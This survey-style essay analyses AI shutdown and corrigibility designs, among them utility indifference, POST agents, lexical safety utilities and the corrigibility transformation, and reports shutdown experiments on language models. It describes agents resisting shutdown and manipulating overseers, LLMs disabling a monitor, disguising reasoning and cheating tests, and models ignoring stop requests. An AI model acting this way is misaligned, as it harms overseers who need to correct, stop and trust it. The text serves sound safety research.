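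Adding "something else" to the agent's list of possible utility functions avoids the contradiction. The agent could give three utility functions a probability of 1 per cent each and "something else" the remaining 97 per cent. It could then expect any function it picked to be wrong, without contradicting itself, and shut down. But it might still learn how its reasoning goes wrong by comparing its conclusions with people's decisions. It could then correct for the error and no longer need to defer, just as a hiker who has checked a faulty compass against a few landmarks no longer needs a guide.

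Yudkowsky offered the comparison as a direction for research. Some non-standard decision theories can represent Death in Damascus well, but they disagree about how to reason in it, and it wasn't clear to him at the time that any of them could be adapted to shutdown.

### Oversight that catches the agent's mistakes

An agent can expect to make mistakes without expecting all its reasoning to fail. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 preprint on how a capable agent would view people's power to override it, emphasizes this point. In its model, the agent expects to achieve *X*\* of its goal if nobody intervenes, and *X*\* − *d* if people may intervene. The discount *d* is *vL*, where *v* is the probability that they intervene and *L* is the average loss to the goal when they do. An agent with a settled goal therefore benefits from anything that makes intervention less likely, unless the attempt sets the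 goal back more than it advances it.

The preprint exempts agents with well-founded uncertainty about their goals, for the reasons given in the off-switch game. It also counts an agent as settled only if the agent sees no corrective value in oversight. An agent that knows exactly what people want is therefore not settled if it still expects them to catch errors in its plans.

Suppose one plan in twenty contains a mistake that would lose 100, measured by the agent's goal, and each of the others would gain 10. The overseers stop 80 per cent of the faulty plans and 10 per cent of the good ones. On average, they prevent a loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 per plan and block a gain of 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95, so the agent does better with them. But if the agent improves until only one plan in a hundred is faulty, they prevent a loss of 0.8 and block a gain of 0.99, so it does better without them.

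The agent can therefore keep deferring after it is no longer uncertain about its goal, but it stops once it becomes more reliable than its overseers by a large enough margin. This is why the preprint calls the expected value of correction "a wasting asset". The exemption for uncertainty applies only while the agent has a good reason to be uncertain, so it also ends once the agent has learned its goal correctly. The model covers a single round, so it leaves out an agent that accepts corrections while they are useful and evades its overseers later.

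An agent that reached this point with a benevolent goal would have no reason to get rid of people, but it might still manipulate the few who can stop it, or make itself so indispensable that they never would. The preprint estimates that about 20,000 people work at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. Concern for these overseers' welfare would hardly deter an agent that counts everyone's welfare equally, because even if manipulation destroyed all of theirs, the total would fall by only about 0.00025 per cent.

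This changes if people everywhere care about keeping control, because the agent would then harm all of them by manipulating the overseers. Thorstad similarly argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would probably care whether it evades an order that expresses them. The agent could keep this concern after fully updating, since it would have learned that people want it to obey. But it would weigh that wish against their other wishes. If being obeyed is worth 3 to Alice, a fully updated Rob will still override her when it is sure that following her order would lose her more than 3.

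The preprint also reports a test of whether current AI models can work out the settled agent's incentive. Eight models from different developers received a description of an agent with a settled goal, whose overseers could override it and had nothing to teach it. In 60 of 79 answers, the models concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI need not be superhuman to follow such reasoning. The test doesn't show that any of the models would act on the reasoning. The description also ruled out any corrective value in the overseers' intervention, which is in dispute for a real agent. A single AI model scored the answers and was not blinded to the test's purpose.

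### Adding a strict ranking

Benavoli and colleagues combine uncertainty with a strict ranking of goals and with their proposal to let people leave options unranked. The paper proves that a robot with no uncertainty still does worse by deferring to someone who sometimes errs, so that proposal doesn't preserve deference after learning.

The strict ranking comes in when the paper turns to shutdown. A person tells the robot either to shut down or to stay on. The robot can then leave things as they are, block its shutdown, cause it, or let her choose. The paper requires that:

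- the robot never blocks shutdown after an order to shut down;
- it never causes shutdown after an order to stay on;
- preferences about tasks don't depend on preferences about shutdown, or the other way round.

Under the third condition, the robot's utility is the sum of a shutdown score, for shutting down or staying on, and a task score. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the other two conditions can then hold for every task only if the shutdown score depends on which order the person gave. In the simplest version, the robot gets a bonus for obeying her that is larger than anything it could gain on the task by disobeying.

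If a robot's task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 for allowing shutdown is enough to outweigh it. A robot with three such tasks could gain up to 30 by blocking its shutdown, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but then all obedient actions would score infinity, and the robot couldn't tell good work from bad.

The paper proposes keeping the scores for obedience and the task separate. The robot compares actions by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean because no gain on the task, however large, can make up for any loss of obedience. A robot told to shut down does so even if it is certain that it could gain 1,000 on the task by carrying on. Its obedience comes entirely from this ranking, so it would remain obedient however much it learned. Uncertainty affects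 only whether it lets the person decide about the task.

The robot probably couldn't learn this ranking from examples of people's choices. If the examples didn't record which order the person had given, the robot would learn only whether people usually preferred shutdown, and would block or cause shutdown accordingly. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the ranking in, but leave how to do so to future work. They also assume that people make no mistakes about the shutdown order itself.

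In this game, the order comes before the robot acts, so the conditions don't cover a robot that tries to influence which order it gets. A robot that will obey either order gets the same obedience score from both, so its preference between them depends only on the task. If it can do more of the task by staying on, it has a reason to keep the person from ordering it to shut down.

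## Designs that base deference on something other than uncertainty

The strict ranking that Benavoli and colleagues propose would make a robot obey shutdown orders no matter how much it had learned. Several other designs also give an agent a reason to defer that doesn't depend on what it knows. Such an agent could know exactly what people want, or be certain of something false, and still let them switch it off. These designs usually make the agent less useful, and each has its own way of failing.

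### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives people do not fully understand. Someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the slightest sign that it is turning against them. This does not make people safe, because the AI can remove the threat by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong then asks what would change if the AI were indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

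To make an agent indifferent, its designers compensate it for shutting down. Let *N* be the utility function for its normal work and *S* one that rewards shutting down. In the version by Soares and colleagues, slightly simplified, the agent's utility is

*N* if nobody presses the shutdown button, and
*S* + *f* if somebody does,

where the compensation is

*f* = E[*N* | no press] − E[*S* | press].

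Both averages assume that the agent goes on to maximize the function in question. Once someone presses the button, the agent can no longer change *f*, so shutting down is the only way it can raise its score.

The coffee robot scores 10 for a delivery and expects a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Without compensation, its expected score was 8 if it left the switch alone and 9 if it disabled the switch. If *S* is 1 when the robot shuts down after a press and 0 when it carries on, the compensation *f* is 10 − 1 = 9. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 + 9) = 10, and disabling it is still worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. If somebody presses the button, the robot shuts down, because shutting down scores 1 + 9 = 10 and carrying on scores 0 + 9 = 9.

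If the robot learns, or mistakenly comes to believe, that the delivery is worth 15, *f* rises to 14 and the robot still gains nothing by disabling the switch. Compensation therefore works whether the agent has learned everything or has learned the wrong goal. Armstrong later adapted the idea to agents whose utility functions change, which would remove their reason to resist a new goal as well as shutdown.

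The drawbacks follow from the formula. Averaged over both cases, the agent's expected utility is

Pr(no press) · E[*N* | no press] + Pr(press) · (E[*S* | press] + *f*) = E[*N* | no press].

So the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that people will switch off a gardening robot at noon. It can finish a job worth 5 by then, or start a job worth 6 that takes until evening. The longer job is worth only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 to them on average, but the robot starts it because 6 is more than 5. People would also like the robot to keep its off switch working, but it is at best indifferent to the switch. If the wire to the switch comes loose, the robot won't give up even 0.01 of value to reattach it.

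The agent can also raise E[*N* | no press] by changing *when* the button is pressed, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a delivery is worth 10 or 0, and the robot can build a device that presses the button whenever the delivery is worth 0. Without the device, the average over the cases with no press is 5. With it, the button stays unpressed only when the delivery is worth 10, so the average is 10. The robot would give up almost 5 points to build the device, even though it has no effect on the coin. The agent therefore has a reason to get its button pressed, although it was meant to have no interest in the button.

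### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Exact indifference is also fragile. If an agent values a short run and a long run equally, adding one coin to the reward for the long run makes the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Elliott Thornley proposes giving the agent a lack of preference that persists when one option improves slightly. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

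Thornley wants to train agents that prefer some trajectories, or whole runs, to others of the same length, but have no preference between trajectories of different lengths and choose between those at random. Thornley abbreviates this as POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", and Thorstad, who criticises the proposal, uses the same abbreviation.

A real agent can seldom choose exactly how long it will run. Whatever it does, people might shut it down early or late, and its actions only change the probabilities. Thornley therefore extends the condition to gambles. He also assumes that a competent agent with no preference between several results will not pay to make one of them more likely. From this he proves that, when two options leave the same shutdown times possible, the agent chooses option A over option B if

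- A is at least as good as B for every possible shutdown time, and
- A is better than B for at least one of them.

The choice does not depend on how likely each option makes each shutdown time.

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about paperclips. It can resist shutdown, but resisting uses up resources that would have made one paperclip.

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Average |
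|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it, separately for early and late shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in each case, so it allows shutdown.

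The proof holds whatever the agent prefers among trajectories of the same length. Whether the agent has learned the human objective perfectly or learned a wrong one, it would rank those trajectories by the objective it learned and would not give up anything to run for longer. The theorem therefore covers the case that the uncertainty approach leaves open, in which the agent is no longer uncertain, provided that learning does not create preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

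Thornley argues that such an agent, though it has no preference between short and long trajectories, would choose reliably between allowing and resisting shutdown rather than at random. A competent agent never considers any shutdown time completely impossible, so both options leave the same times possible. The theorem therefore applies, and the agent chooses the option that uses fewer resources. It may still block shutdown by accident, for example by building its factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient place, so Thornley suggests installing several separate ways to shut it down.

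The agent would not be useful if it could compare two options only when one was at least as good for every shutdown time. Thornley therefore derives a fuller rule, in which the agent gives each shutdown time a fixed weight and adds up the weighted utilities. This agent behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down, but it can still invest, for example by giving up one dollar now to earn three later.

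But Thornley's agent can also be reckless. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can make $1 by honest work or $2 by theft. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running afterwards if it works honestly and a 1 per cent chance if it steals, and if it is still running it makes another $100. Honest work is therefore worth $100 on average and theft $3. Thornley's agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as bad. This is a good answer for mistakes that people can repair, but it doesn't help if the reckless act is a catastrophe.

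Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who argues against paying tax. He reasons that the authorities will either jail him or not, and that in both cases he is better off keeping the money. He ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent ignores that a longer run would let it do more good.

Thornley considers a similar comparison and replies that the tax-dodger's reasoning fails because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The agent has no such preference between long and short runs, so its reasoning is consistent. This is true but doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint, because the people who use the agent may well prefer the longer run.

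Another objection, from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), is that these agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose a kitchen robot receives such a command and is 99.9 per cent sure that it will take effect. The robot has time either to turn off the stove, which is worth 5 if the robot shuts down, or to start tomorrow's dough, which is worth 6 if the robot keeps running. If shutting down and continuing to run have equal weight, it starts the dough and leaves the stove on. Its designers can give early shutdown more weight, but they have to fix the weights in advance, so the weights cannot change when a command arrives.

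These agents can also manage the news, which means changing which runs last the full time so that average earnings among those runs rise. Thornley describes an agent that has earned $2 and will earn $3 more if a coin lands the right way, but in that case people will probably shut it down before it can earn the $3. The agent can build a second robot that would protect it only if the coin lands that way. The robot would raise the agent's average earnings among full-length runs from $2.50 to $3.33, so the agent builds it if it is free but not if it costs $1. Thornley expects commitments of this kind to cost enough in practice to deter the agent, and the cheapest ones to be easy for people to spot. But whether the price deters the agent depends on the stakes. If the coin decided $30 instead of $3, the $1 robot would add more than $7 to the average for full-length runs after its price, and the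 agent would build it.

### Five utilities in strict order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores, in this order of priority:

1. deference: +1 for waiting for human approval, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

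The agent maximises a weighted sum, α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + α₃*U*₃ + α₄*U*₄ + α₅*U*₅, with weights so far apart that gains on the lower scores can't make up for a loss of deference. This requires a limit, *B*, on how good or bad the task result can be. With this limit, a bonus for obedience doesn't have to grow with the size of the task, a requirement that was a difficulty for Benavoli and colleagues.

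Suppose *B* is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting scores 10 for deference and acting without approval scores −10, a difference of 20. By acting, the agent could gain at most 12 on truth, 5 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, or 19 in total. So it waits, even if it is certain that the action is good and that the human will refuse it.

Nayebi's theorem for a single round covers any set of weights with large enough gaps between them. An agent that maximises the weighted sum always waits for approval when it can, leaves the off switch working, sends only true messages and avoids irreversible effects. Within these limits, it does its task as well as possible. The result holds regardless of what the agent and the human each know, and of how often the human makes mistakes.

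Such an agent loses value whenever the human it defers to makes a mistake. When Rob believed a hotel was worth between −10 and 90 to Alice and her answer was misleading 2 per cent of the time, Rob did better to book without asking. Under Nayebi's design, Rob would ask anyway and lose 0.32. That loss is small, but a self-driving car with the same priorities would also wait for approval from a toddler in the back seat.

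The loss can be greater if each side knows something the other doesn't. In the file-deletion game, for example, an assistant that always asks does worse than one that sometimes runs the code without asking. But Nayebi also lets the assistant send messages, so it could tell the woman which version its code is for and would then lose nothing by asking.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average, because it only leaves decisions to people. To show that his design benefits people, he assumes that switching the agent off does no harm in itself and that the human switches it off whenever that is better given what she knows. But the truth score measures only whether each statement is true. Rob could tell Alice that the hotel has a sea view and leave out the building site next door. If Rob's task score were wrong, he could use such omissions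 to get her approval for things she wouldn't want.

Over many rounds, the guarantee is much weaker. The agent can now build other agents, which inherit its five scores, and Nayebi allows for small errors in the scores it has learned and in its planning. He bounds the probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The bound is proportional to the size of the errors and to

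1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹,

where *T* is the number of rounds and γ is the discount factor, which says how much the agent values the next round compared with this one.

The theorem also requires safety margins larger than 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the sum of the first four weights and the largest possible task term. The margin for irreversible effects is always smaller than α₄, and the gaps between the weights make *M* larger than 4.5α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ is below 0.1. Larger weights don't relax this limit, because they raise both sides of the requirement equally.

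The theorem thus covers only agents that value the next round less than a tenth as much as the present one. For these agents, the sum above exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. Nayebi also models a gradual loss of human control, and proves that the chance of it stays below 1 as long as the agent avoids the failures above. For ten rounds and a nearly complete loss of control, his bound on that chance is about 95 per cent. These results do not cover the agents in Yudkowsky's argument, which give something up now for the sake of what they will do later.

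Nayebi also proves that if an attacker rewrites the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the altered version will ever violate the conditions. Such a procedure could decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which is known to be impossible. People can still test efficiently for violations within a fixed number of steps.

For today's language models, Nayebi suggests measuring the scores with existing tools, such as tests of factual accuracy for truth. He regards the rest as an ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting enough good data. But an agent that learned a faulty score for deference would pursue it with the highest priority, so its designers would need to get it right before the agent could resist a correction.

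### The corrigibility transformation

In 2020 Koen Holtman developed a version of utility indifference, with proofs, that adds a term to the agent's utility to cancel the expected effect of a change of goal. Hudson objects that this approach has problems when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. Hudson's own method, first published in 2025, converts almost any goal into a version under which the agent accepts updates, including shutdown.

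The construction has three steps:

1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Each action *a* then has two versions, *a*₀, which refuses any update that arrives, and *a*₁, which accepts it.
2. For each action, predict *Q*(*a*₀), the total future reward under the original goal if the agent refuses updates.
3. Give the agent a new reward, *Q*(*a*₀) for the refusing version and *Q*(*a*₀) + δ for the accepting one, where δ is a small bonus.

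The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards. Long-term results affect its choice only through the prediction.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching a target, but must cross a tile where a shutdown request occurs half the time. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks these requests, which reduces its score by 1 point. The bonus δ is 0.1.

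| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block requests, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Block requests, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes straight to the target and ignores any request to shut down. If its designers made refusal impossible without changing its goal, it would block the requests first, because 9 is more than 5. Under the new goal, it goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

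A robot that can refuse requests without losing reward has no reason to take the detour to block them. The new reward then removes its reason to refuse, because accepting earns δ more than refusing. If the robot learns more about the value of reaching the target, both rewards change by the same amount, so the difference remains δ. The robot accepts changes even if its original goal is wrong. The household robot that kept a woman supplied with cigarettes would let its programmers replace its rule, because its reward for accepting the new rule is calculated as if it will keep following the old one.

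Hudson proves that the new goal never gives the agent a reason to avoid updates, as long as the original goal did not include its own survival as an end in itself. Until somebody requests an update, the agent also performs as well as it would have under the original goal, assuming the world responds the same way to both agents. No other goal that meets Hudson's definition of corrigibility does better.

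The comparison stops at the first update, which is where the drawback appears. Because every prediction assumes that the agent will refuse, the agent plans as if nobody will ever shut it down. The gardening robot that people will probably switch off at noon would again start the job that takes until evening. But it would have no reason to rig the button to raise its prediction. A device that presses the button after a bad coin toss doesn't raise the prediction, because the prediction also covers the bad tosses.

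The design has gaps of its own. Nothing discourages the agent from blocking updates if it loses nothing by it, so Hudson advises making it lose at least a little by disrupting the update channels. The agent may also block updates as a side effect of its work. Hudson penalises actions that create agents that don't accept updates, but this requires a list of such actions, and Hudson leaves a full definition of them to others.

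Giving an agent a way to refuse updates without penalty is also risky. If training only partly instils the new goal, an agent that still has its original goal can use this ability against its designers. Hudson answers that an agent starts training with the properties that make it accept updates, since it would need some training signal to develop long-term goals instead. But Hudson adds that nobody can be certain how a neural network will change.

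In a small grid world, Hudson tested agents that had to pass two kinds of shutdown tile. They were supposed to obey the kind that belonged to their overseers and disable the other. Agents with the transformed goal usually did so. Agents with the ordinary goal almost never did, and neither did agents that got extra reward for updates or agents that had to accept them. In another test, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. In this test, a large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation, but agents trained with it sometimes ignored ripe fruit beside them and went looking for supervised fruit to get updated.

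Hudson also gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found they meant to cheat, and instructed them either to pass the tests or to pursue the transformed version of that goal.

| | Told to pass the tests | Also told how to disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
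|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

With the transformed goal, the models cheated as often as before but almost entirely stopped trying to avoid shutdown. The design should produce this result, since it leaves the original goal unchanged. But Hudson described the transformed goal only in a prompt, so the result shows that these models can follow such a description. It does not show that training would give a model the goal, or that a model with a strong goal of its own would follow the prompt.

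### Corrigibility as the only goal

All these designs start with an agent that has some other goal and try to stop that goal from interfering with shutdown. In 2024 Max Harms proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Such an agent would fetch coffee because people asked it to, and would stop if they told it to. It would have no separate goal of delivering the coffee, so it would lose nothing by shutting down. Learning more about people would make it better at helping them but would not give it a goal that could conflict with their orders.

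An agent like this would also have no values that might lead it to refuse a harmful order, so whether it is used for harm would depend on who gives the orders. Hudson warns of a similar danger with the corrigibility transformation, since whoever controls the update channel could replace a goal that benefits everyone with one that serves private interests.

The proposal also needs a definition of corrigibility precise enough for an agent to maximise. People dispute whether Harms's formal version brings back the problem of fully updated deference, and the answer depends largely on what the definition rewards. A definition might score the agent by how well the results fit what people really want. An agent that had learned what they want would then score highest by acting on that knowledge and ignoring any order it thought mistaken, as in the original argument.

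The definition could instead require that the result would have been different if people had wanted something different. This rules out an agent that imposes one fixed outcome on everyone. But an agent that inferred people's wishes from their faces or diaries and acted on them would pass, even if it never waited for an order. To preserve deference after the agent has learned what people want, the definition has to require that people's wishes take effect through their own decisions. The agent then can't replace those decisions with its predictions, however accurate they are.

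The definition itself could still contain mistakes. Suppose it counts an order as genuine even if the agent obtained it by flattery, and the programmers want to correct this. A defender can argue that the agent would accept the correction, because the instruction to change its goal is itself an order, and following orders is all it wants. An agent with any other goal would not have this reason to accept a change to that goal.

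Whether this works depends on how the agent values future orders. Suppose it scores 1 for each order it follows and expects 100 more orders. After the correction, it would no longer flatter people into giving easy orders, so by its present definition it would score only 0.9 for each. It would gain 1 by accepting the correction and lose 10 later, so it has a reason to refuse. The designers could avoid this by having it count only the current order, but then it would have no reason to repair a broken off switch today so that people could use it tomorrow.

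## Agents that have been built and tested

The agents in the argument so far hold explicit probabilities over possible objectives and choose the action that scores best on average. The most capable AI systems in use are trained neural networks, and their developers never write such probabilities into them. It is therefore unclear how far the argument applies to these systems, or whether anyone could build one using the uncertainty approach.

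### What training leaves open

Assistance games fit most naturally with machines that plan explicitly, because a programmer can write uncertainty about human wishes into the planner. In deep learning, training adjusts a network, in effect searching a huge space of programs for one that performs well on the training examples. The resulting program does the reasoning, and training constrains only its behaviour on those examples.

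Suppose developers train a household assistant and reward it for asking before it throws away anything its owner might want. One possible program keeps track of what the owner may want and asks when her answer could change its decision. Another asks before it throws anything away. If every object in training was one she might want, the two programs behave identically there, and developers can't tell from the training results which one they have. After a year with the same owner, the first program has learned what she keeps and has stopped asking, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts, while the second still asks about everything, including banana skins.

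A network may learn to defer for a reason other than the intended one, which weakens the uncertainty approach as a way to build trained systems. But this possibility also limits the argument against the approach, because that argument predicts a loss of deference only in systems that behave as if they had probabilities over objectives. *The Veto Variable* reports that there is disagreement about how common agents with settled goals are, and that the answer is untested where it depends on agents being sure of their own competence.

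A designer would also need good explicit probabilities for an enormous range of possible goals, and no established method provides them for the tasks that current systems do. Some researchers therefore treat the off-switch game as an explanation of why people want machines to defer, not as a design to implement directly.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

Explicit uncertainty has worked in at least one fairly complicated setting. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. Russell and Dragan, who had worked on the off-switch game, were co-authors.

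Only the person, not the assistant, can see the plan of the house. They work in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid with ten types of block, including air. Every correct placement or removal of a block scores 1 and every incorrect one loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals.

A standard trial-and-error learning method did badly. The assistant had to work out both what the person was building and how to help from the same noisy score, and because most of its early blocks were wrong, it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two problems. A neural network predicts the person's next action and the probability of each type of block at each grid position in the finished house. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then tries out sequences of moves and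 averages each sequence's score over the predicted houses. The gardening robot used the same kind of average, but the assistant recalculates it as it watches the person build.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person and compared eight ways of simulating one. The two simulations that assumed people pursue their goal almost optimally predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of recorded players. Theorem 1 of the off-switch game assumes a perfectly rational human, which is similar to the assumption that led to the worst assistants in this block game.

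The table shows how the finished assistant did with one of these simulated people. The two agents it is compared with learned by imitation, as language models do early in their training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates people building | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
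| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an AI assistant that imitated an expert, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

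Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. The assistant treats such a correction as evidence about the plan and can still act on its own conclusion. It can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. The game has no off switch and no move that leaves a decision to the player, and Laidlaw and colleagues don't report measuring how the assistant's deference changed as its uncertainty fell. If the argument about fully updated deference applies to it, an assistant that was sure enough of the plan would treat a broken block as the player's mistake and replace it.

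They suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a person with a hidden task, another would judge the result, and the assistant would gain by asking questions. This might well produce better assistants, but it would not settle which program the training had selected unless the designers also built in a separate goal predictor like the one in Minecraft.

### How much an assistant can learn

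The argument assumes that the agent can eventually learn what people want, or at least everything it thinks worth learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a person and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see the score they share. The preference may change every round, but their actions can't affect how it changes.

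Suppose a woman has a remote control with three buttons, and her robot cook knows twenty dishes. Her mood varies from evening to evening, and each dish suits only some moods. They have to settle on a dish for each button, without discussing it, so that she gets something she likes as often as possible.

The paper compares the players' total score with that of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight. Its efficient algorithms achieve at least a fraction 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 per cent) of that score in the long run. Over *T* rounds, any total shortfall below this level grows roughly as *T*³ᐟ⁴, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, four times as many are enough.

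No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the best result in every such game, unless a widely held assumption about hard computational problems is false. In the remote control example, the robot could easily check all 1,140 ways to choose three dishes out of twenty, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as buttons and dishes are added. Choosing the dishes that together suit the most moods is a known hard problem with the same 63 per cent limit, so the limit carries over to these games.

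The 63 per cent figure is a worst-case limit on how well two players coordinate, and many games are easier. It is not a limit on how much an assistant can learn about what people want or how certain it can become. A robot that has settled on a poor set of dishes may be quite sure of them. A veto could then help the woman a good deal, but the model does not include a veto or an off switch.

The changing preference matters more for deference, because even a robot that has learned the best possible code can't know the woman's mood in advance and needs her to press a button every evening. Yudkowsky's argument is about preferences that stay the same long enough for an agent to learn them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed preference to later work, so their results don't show that full updating is impossible.

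They also prove that learning can fail if preferences depend on the players' earlier actions. With three preferences and only two signals, an opponent who chose each preference to cause the most trouble could make the pair lose at least a sixth of a point per round forever, compared with the best strategies in hindsight. People's wishes do respond to what their assistants do, but seldom in the way that would cause the most trouble.

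### A language model that weighs its questions

Designers can also add explicit uncertainty to a language model from outside. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant for ambiguous requests that works in several steps:

1. A language model lists things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
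2. It imagines how a user with each of these intentions would answer a question.
3. The assistant estimates how much better it could do after hearing the answer.
4. It asks only if this improvement is worth the user's time and trouble.

The gardening robot did the same calculation when it considered looking for a plan in the shed. On a set of household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask them, which satisfied 44 per cent. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the assistant often calculated that asking first would gain nothing.

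The probabilities are only as good as the language model's scores. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the model give its scores in words instead of deriving them from the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text, which often change with typing errors or text length.

An assistant of this kind should stop asking once it expects to learn too little from the answers, as an agent in the argument would. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes asking from deferring, because an agent that asks for clarification keeps control of the decision. Neth's Rob could similarly listen to Alice and then book the hotel anyway. The household experiment measured how often the assistant asked and how well it served the user, but not whether it would let the user stop it.

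### Shutdown experiments on language models

Other experiments do test shutdown. Thorstad reports that in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with maths problems, an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted 2 per cent of the time. In DeepMind's follow-up, resistance also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. That explanation would be unlikely to reassure an agent intent on its own survival, so unclear instructions probably explain much of the original result.

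In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) describe a larger experiment that allows for doubts about who is giving the order. The colleagues include Thornley, who proposed the agents with preferences only between runs of equal length. The team took recordings of AI agents and developers working on programming and other computer tasks, inserted a request to stop, and gave each recording to a model to continue. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

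The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one benchmark, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench, and 1.4 per cent on real developers' sessions. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results and those of a smaller experiment without the signature check. In the last column, the request to stop came from text planted in a file or database, so the model was wrong to stop.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
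|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable caution about forged orders. Such caution can't explain all of it, because 61 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

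We can't learn much about fully updated deference from either experiment, because the experimenters did not vary what the models knew about the objective or measure how sure the models were of it. A model that always stops may do so because it was trained to follow instructions. Its behaviour would then be no evidence against the argument, which concerns agents that defer *because* they are uncertain. A model that carries on may be confident of its goal, but it may also distrust the request or have misread it. Biyani and colleagues had another model classify the reasons given in the failures. Depending on the setting, 12 to 26 per cent of the reasons were that the task came first, and 8 to 39 per cent were that the request seemed suspicious. They warn that such statements don't establish a model's real motive.

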